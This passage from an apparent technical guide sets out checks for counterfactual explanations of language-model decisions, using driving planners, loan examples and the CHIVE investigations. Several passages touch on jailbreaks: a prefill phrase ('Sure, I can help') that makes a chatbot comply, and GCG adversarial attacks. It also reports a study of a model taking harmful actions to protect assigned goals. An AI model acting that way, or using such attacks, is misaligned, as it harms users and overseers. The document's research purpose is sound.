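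The high flip rates on film reviews also don't apply to decisions made after reasoning, because those models answered in one word. The best evidence on such decisions comes from tests of o3 and the two versions of DeepSeek-R1 by Mayne and colleagues. When the models were asked for the smallest edit that would change their decision, o3's edits did so in 32 to 50% of cases and the DeepSeek models' edits in 10 to 34%, even though the inputs had at most four features. With a longer input, a model has more to get wrong, and it would also have to predict how its reasoning would change. The newest of these models, o3, dates from April 2025, and later ones may do better.

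A program could run each proposed edit in a new conversation, give the model the result and ask for a smaller or larger change. The model would then no longer have to predict its own decision, which the models did badly. Each attempt would require one complete run, or several if the output is sampled.

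## Checking an explanation before relying on it

An edit can flip the decision in repeated new runs and still mislead the person who relies on it. For example, the rest of the output may ignore the new decision, or the flip may depend on one exact wording. Six checks catch such failures:

| Check | Failure it catches | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rest of the output follow the decision token? | The edit changes a token but not what the system does | The digit for a lane change comes before a path that stays in the lane |
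| Does the method find a known cause? | The search changes whatever is easiest to change | The search leaves a planted cause alone, or changes everything else as often |
| Does acting on the explanation change behaviour? | The edit points to something the model can do without | The model behaves much the same after someone removes the feature |
| Does the edit reveal a reason or exploit a quirk? | The flip depends on the exact text | The flip disappears when someone rewords the edit |
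| Would other edits serve as well? | One cause among several passes for the only one | A new search that leaves the same features alone also finds a flip |
| Can a reader predict the model on new inputs? | The explanation sounds convincing but tells the reader nothing | Readers predict no better with it than without it |

### Whether the output follows the decision token

A search that targets the decision token relies on the assumption that the rest of the output will agree with it. Cardiel and colleagues base this assumption partly on attacks in which a chatbot made to begin its reply with words such as "Sure, I can help" often complies with a request it would otherwise have refused. In their test, described earlier, the digit and the planned path agreed in 100.0% of outputs on edited scenes for Llama 3, 91.8% for Mistral and 90.0% for Qwen2.5.

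The last two rates match 45 of 49 scenes and 81 of 90, the full test sets, so they probably include scenes where the search failed to flip the digit and the planner had no new decision to follow. If all the disagreements were among the flips, the agreement rate for flips would be 37 of 41 for Mistral (90%) and 44 of 53 for Qwen2.5 (83%). An auditor should calculate the rate for flips alone.

The gap between a model's first-token answer and its written answer can be much larger without a rigid template. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six chat models multiple-choice questions and compared the most probable option letter at the first token with the written answer. On questions about public issues, the two disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals and the prompt's format each caused part of the gap. When the prompt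 included a sample answer of "C", the largest model favoured C as its first token about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

An answer letter can also be an ordinary word. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example "A possible answer could be C". A search that maximises the probability of the token "A" could succeed by making the model open with that sentence. They reduced such errors by starting the model's reply with a phrase that ends in "my answer is". Across 14 benchmarks, this raised average accuracy by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points, depending on the model. But the model then no longer writes its own opening, so an auditor who finds a flip this way still has to confirm it in a run without the phrase.

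More recent results show that a token's effect depends on what it commits the model to. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to start their answers with each of the 20 most probable first tokens. Gemma4-31B-it put almost all the probability on one token, but its answers were correct about equally often whichever token came first. The first word of a worked solution usually commits the model to very little, so it would be a poor target for a search.

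A model's explicit choice can predict much more of what it writes next. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct goals that it could protect only by doing something harmful. When the model first had to use a single token to choose between the harmful action and refusal, its choice predicted almost perfectly which tool call (a command to other software) it then wrote. This result covers only one model, and the prompt explicitly asked for the choice.

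In a longer task, the model may never make the choice at all. Jaipersaud and Creager therefore split the rate of harmful actions into two factors:

P(harm) = P(the model either does harm or refuses) · P(harm | it does one of the two)

Suppose a model does harm in 30% of runs, refuses in 60% and does neither in 10%. After an edit, it does harm in 10%, refuses in 20% and does neither in 70%. The harm rate has fallen by two-thirds, but only because the model reaches the decision less often. When it does reach it, it still chooses harm a third of the time. In Jaipersaud and Creager's simulated environments, low harm rates came mostly from runs that never reached the decision, so an auditor of an agent should count those runs separately.

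### Whether the method finds a cause that someone planted

Nobody knows the true causes of an ordinary model's decisions, so Cardiel and colleagues trained two planners on data in which they had planted causes. In one planner's data, every vehicle that changed left was a car and every vehicle that changed right was a truck. In the other's, the last digit of the surrounding vehicles' speeds was 1, 4 or 7 for a left change, 2, 5 or 8 for keeping the lane, and 3, 6 or 9 for a right change.

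A planted link is useful for this test only if the planner has learned it. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false predictions, shows that both planners had:

| Planner | Data with the planted link | Ordinary data | Data with the link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle type | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Last digit | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

An ordinary planner with the same amount of training scored 0.91 on ordinary data. Cardiel and colleagues then ran DRIV-EX on scenes where the planted feature did not already point to the target manoeuvre, and examined the successful edits:

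| Planted feature | Cases | Feature changed | Other positions changed | Feature changed to match the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle type | 19 | 89.5% | 8.0% | 84.2% |
| Last digit | 135 | 52.9% | 5.3% | 34.0% |

In both planners, the search changed the planted feature about ten times as often as the average of the other positions. The vehicle result is based on 17 of 19 cases, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 69% to 97%, but the lower end is still far above 8%. For the digits, a random change would match the target manoeuvre about a third of the time, because three of the nine other digits match it. The actual share was 64% (34.0 / 52.9).

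The planner with the digit link depended more heavily on the digit, yet the search changed it less often. This may be because a scene can contain several speeds, and changing some of them may be enough. How often the search edits a feature is therefore an unreliable measure of how much the model depends on it.

Someone who saw only one of these explanations might miss the cause. A change from 110.41 to 110.49 km/h looks like a trivial difference in speed, and a reader would have no reason to suspect the last digit, because the pattern appears only across many edits.

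The percentages leave out every scene where the search failed, so they overstate how often a user would find the cause. Because the search changes some tokens more easily than others, the comparison with other positions also needs a control, such as running the same search on a planner without the planted link.

### Whether acting on the explanation changes behaviour

DRIV-EX's edits suggested that the ordinary Llama 3 planner relied too much on sideways velocity. Cardiel and colleagues acted on this by training two more planners, one without the sideways velocity and acceleration and one without any velocity or acceleration. They tested all three on the full set of 24,000 validation scenes. The path errors below are root mean squared errors in metres:

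| Data removed | F1 | Forward error | Sideways error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 753 |
| Sideways motion | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 736 |
| All motion | 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.55 | 631 |

Removing the sideways data prevented 17 collisions, which is too few to distinguish from noise. Because the planners faced the same scenes, the comparison depends only on the scenes where one planner collided and the other did not. If there are m such scenes, the difference has a standard error of about √m. m is at most 753 + 736 = 1,489, which gives a standard error of 39. A drop of 17 would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if m were 75 or less, which would require the planners to have the same outcome in at least 99.7% of scenes. The published results do not include m.

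The drop of 122 after removing all motion data is at least 3.3 standard errors, so the choice of scenes probably doesn't explain it. But Cardiel and colleagues report only one planner for each version of the data, and a second training run might give a different count. Training runs do seem to vary, because the forward error fell from 0.68 to 0.48 when *sideways* data was removed, for no obvious reason.

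The planner may also still have had the information that the researchers meant to remove. The scene description still lists the vehicle's recent positions at intervals of 0.4 seconds. In one published scene with a sideways velocity of −3.49 km/h, the last two positions are 0.38 m apart sideways, which gives a speed of about 3.4 km/h. A planner could learn to make this calculation, in which case deleting the velocity would make little difference.

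A lower collision count does not necessarily mean safer driving either. In the 809 scenes where the recorded manoeuvre would lead to a collision, the ordinary planner predicted a safe manoeuvre 75 times and an unsafe one 734 times. If both counts use the same collision test, only 19 of its 753 collisions happened in other scenes, so nearly all of them came from correctly predicting what the driver did. A planner that predicted less accurately, as the one without motion data did, would then collide less often.

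A more direct test would use what the edits showed. If a strongly negative sideways velocity pushes the planner into unsafe right lane changes, those lane changes should become rarer in scenes with such velocities and stay about as common elsewhere. Training several planners on each version of the data would show whether the difference is larger than the variation between training runs.

### Whether the edit reveals a reason or exploits a quirk

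Searching for a counterfactual explanation closely resembles searching for an adversarial example. GCG, for example, is a competing method to DRIV-EX that began as a way to attack language models. Researchers have no agreed way to tell the two kinds of result apart, and each of the obvious criteria has problems.

Cardiel and colleagues distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial attacks by motivation and constraints. An attacker will use any text that works, while someone who wants an explanation needs a small, plausible change to a particular input. But the motive behind an edit does not affect what we can learn from it about the model, and an attacker also has reasons to keep an edit small and plausible. Cardiel and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their edits for attacks.

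Another criterion is whether the new decision is wrong. If a classifier calls a photograph of a dog a cat after a few pixels change, the new label is wrong because the photograph still shows a dog. In a counterfactual explanation, the new decision can be correct. For example, an applicant with a higher salary may deserve the loan. This criterion works only when there is a correct answer and the edit doesn't change it.

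It can be hard to decide whether sideways velocity is a reason or a shortcut for the driving planner, because the answer depends on the task. When the search changes this velocity from −0.4 to −4.0 km/h, the planner switches to a right lane change. That is sensible if the planner is used to predict what a vehicle will do, as the original LC-LLM was built to do, because a vehicle drifting quickly to the right is probably changing lanes. If the planner is used to plan a safe manoeuvre, the same response can cause a crash.

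Wachter and colleagues emphasised plausibility, which excludes gibberish but would not exclude the last-digit edits, since 110.49 km/h is as plausible a speed as 110.41. The last digit is a quirk because its link to the manoeuvre breaks down outside the training data, where the planner's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.43. Within that data, the digit predicted the manoeuvre almost perfectly, so one could argue that it was a good reason by the standard the planner was trained to meet.

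An experiment can test whether the model's decision depends on the edited feature, but judging whether it *should* requires knowledge of the task. An edit that exploits a quirk of the model can still be an accurate explanation. It is useful to an auditor looking for faults, but not to an applicant who wants to know how to qualify for a loan.

Even when a decision does depend on the edited text, a reader may describe that dependence too broadly. For example, they may say that the model responds to a string's meaning when the flip depends on the exact string. To test this, an auditor can make the same change in meaning with different words, and then reword the original text just as heavily without changing its meaning.

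*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in CHIVE, a system in which one language model investigates another. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looks for unexpected behaviour. For each case it finds, the investigating model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

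In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a small function whose parameters were called "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number by one parameter and adds the other, so with inputs of 10 and 2 it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. That edit alone doesn't show whether the model is misled by the word "max" in particular or by any names that suggest a range. The second explanation is better supported, because "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, and "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

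Karvonen and colleagues excluded from their evaluation edits that changed several things at once and cases of unstable behaviour, such as a character's name switching from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial change to the prompt. They did not expect anyone to be able to predict such effects. An auditor should be more reluctant to discard them. If a loan decision changes after a trivial rewording, there may be no clear reason to report, but the applicant would still want to know that the decision is unstable.

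### Whether other edits would serve as well

A valid edit shows that one change is enough to flip the decision while everything else stays the same, but not that the change is necessary. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone who earns at least £45,000 or has a guarantor. An applicant with neither could qualify by meeting either condition, but if the bank mentions only the salary, she may think she has to earn more.

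Undoing parts of an edit shows which of its changes mattered, but does not reveal other edits that would also change the decision. If an edit raises an applicant's salary and changes her job title, restoring the title shows that only the salary mattered in that edit. It gives no information about the guarantor, which the edit left unchanged. To find alternatives, the auditor has to search again while keeping the salary fixed, and can repeat this until the search finds nothing more. Even then, there may be alternatives that the search cannot reach.

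Some causes do not appear in any single change. Jaipersaud and Creager had their model compare goals by importance and harms by severity, and used the results to predict its choice for each pairing of a goal with a harm. They measured the choice by its log-odds, which is positive when the model favours harm. A simple sum of a term for the goal and a term for the harm explained over half of the variation in pairings they had held back. Invented numbers show what such a sum means for a search:

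| Change | Log-odds of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 27% |
| More important goal | −0.2 | 45% |
| Less severe harm | −0.4 | 40% |
| Both | +0.4 | 60% |

Neither change alone flips the decision, so testing one change at a time would find no counterfactual, even though both features have a large effect. When effects add up, as they do here, an auditor can predict the result of other combinations from a few measurements, but when they interact, the auditor has to test each combination.

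Edits that *fail* to change the behaviour are also informative. In another CHIVE case, a model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. In the investigation, the model did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript. The absence of the substitution in those languages suggests that the behaviour is specific to MATLAB, which the MATLAB cases alone could not establish.

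Multiple counterfactuals also let the person writing the explanation choose which to show. A bank could show an applicant the edit to her salary and leave out one that changed only her postcode. Either explanation would be accurate, but the applicant would have no way of knowing about the one left out. The bank should therefore disclose how many edits it found and how it chose among them.

Even a long list of edits concerns only one input. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to build a general account from such local results. Their method has a model name the concepts that distinguish its decisions, such as sensitivity to light in a patient's description of a migraine. The model then rewrites each text in a chain of 11 steps. At each step, it tries to change one concept at a time, and the method keeps a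 rewrite only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. An algorithm then uses the results to draw a graph of how the concepts affect one another and the decision.

This covers far more cases than a single edit, but it relies on the model to name the concepts, recognise them and rewrite the text. The graph also assumes that the text affects the decision only through the named concepts. If a planner relied on the last digit of a speed, it would probably not name that digit as a concept, and the graph would omit it.

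### Whether a reader can predict the model on new inputs

Someone who understands why a model made a decision should be able to predict some of its other decisions. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. The usual test has two phases, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out for question answering. A reader sees an input x, the model's answer y and a new input x″, and predicts the answer to x″. The reader then gets the explanation e and predicts again. The explanation's value is the improvement:

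accuracy given (x, y, e, x″) − accuracy given (x, y, x″)

Readers' accuracy with an explanation means little unless it is compared with their accuracy without one. If they predict the model's behaviour correctly 80% of the time with the explanation and 78% without it, most of their success comes from common sense. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) makes this comparison and finds that models' explanations of their own behaviour do help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs the two phases with both people and language models as readers.

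The benefit depends on the task. In Limpijankit's study, readers predicted news summaries better than medical suggestions. Limpijankit concluded that the test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. An explanation of one medical suggestion may not contain the facts that a reader needs to predict the next one.

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE to test tools that read a model's internal activations. They gave a second language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as effective if it had moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it had moved it by at most 15, and excluded edits in between. In some tests, the second model could also use one of three tools that describe activations in words or as lists of features.

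None of the tools improved the model's predictions. The result was the same with predicting models from three companies and after repeated attempts to make the tools more useful. The tools' outputs often described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Where the feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's output included an explicit statement of this in only 0.6% of cases.

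The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it is absent from the prompt, while an ordinary part of the prompt usually causes natural behaviour. Success with planted causes is therefore limited evidence for DRIV-EX too, although DRIV-EX tests the causal link directly by editing the input instead of reading activations.

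Studies differ on whether a model has an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports an advantage from self-knowledge in frontier models. Karvonen and colleagues found none when they trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the results of edits. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The studies used different models and tasks, so both results may be correct.

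An auditor should also run the test with readers like those who will use the explanation. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour in free text, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

When the counterfactual is an edited input, the auditor can use the original and edited inputs together as the explanation e. Someone who has not seen the edit should supply the new inputs. These should include cases where the decision stays the same, because otherwise a reader who always predicts a flip would score well. For example, a driving engineer who sees that a faster sideways drift caused a lane change might be asked to predict the decision in ten other scenes, some with a fast drift and some without.

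Anyone who can run the model can test it on those scenes instead of predicting what it will do, which is why Karvonen and colleagues call their evaluation a proxy. Prediction matters most to people who cannot run the model, and when nobody can design a clean edit. An applicant who only wants to know what would have changed the decision about her does not need an explanation that passes this check. Passing the check becomes essential when someone presents the explanation as an account of how the model decides in general.

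### What to report

A report of a counterfactual explanation should state:

- the model's version, the decoding settings and the full original and edited inputs;
- whether the model wrote a new prefix for the edited input, and whether the rest of the output followed the new decision;
- how often each decision occurred on both inputs, in how many runs, with the runs used in the search left out;
- how the search worked, how many candidates it tried and how often it finds a planted cause;
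- whether the flip survived rewording, and what happened after control edits that kept the meaning;
- which other edits flipped the decision, which plausible ones did not, and why this one was chosen;
- whether the explanation concerns one decision or the model in general, and in the general case how much it improved readers' predictions on new inputs.
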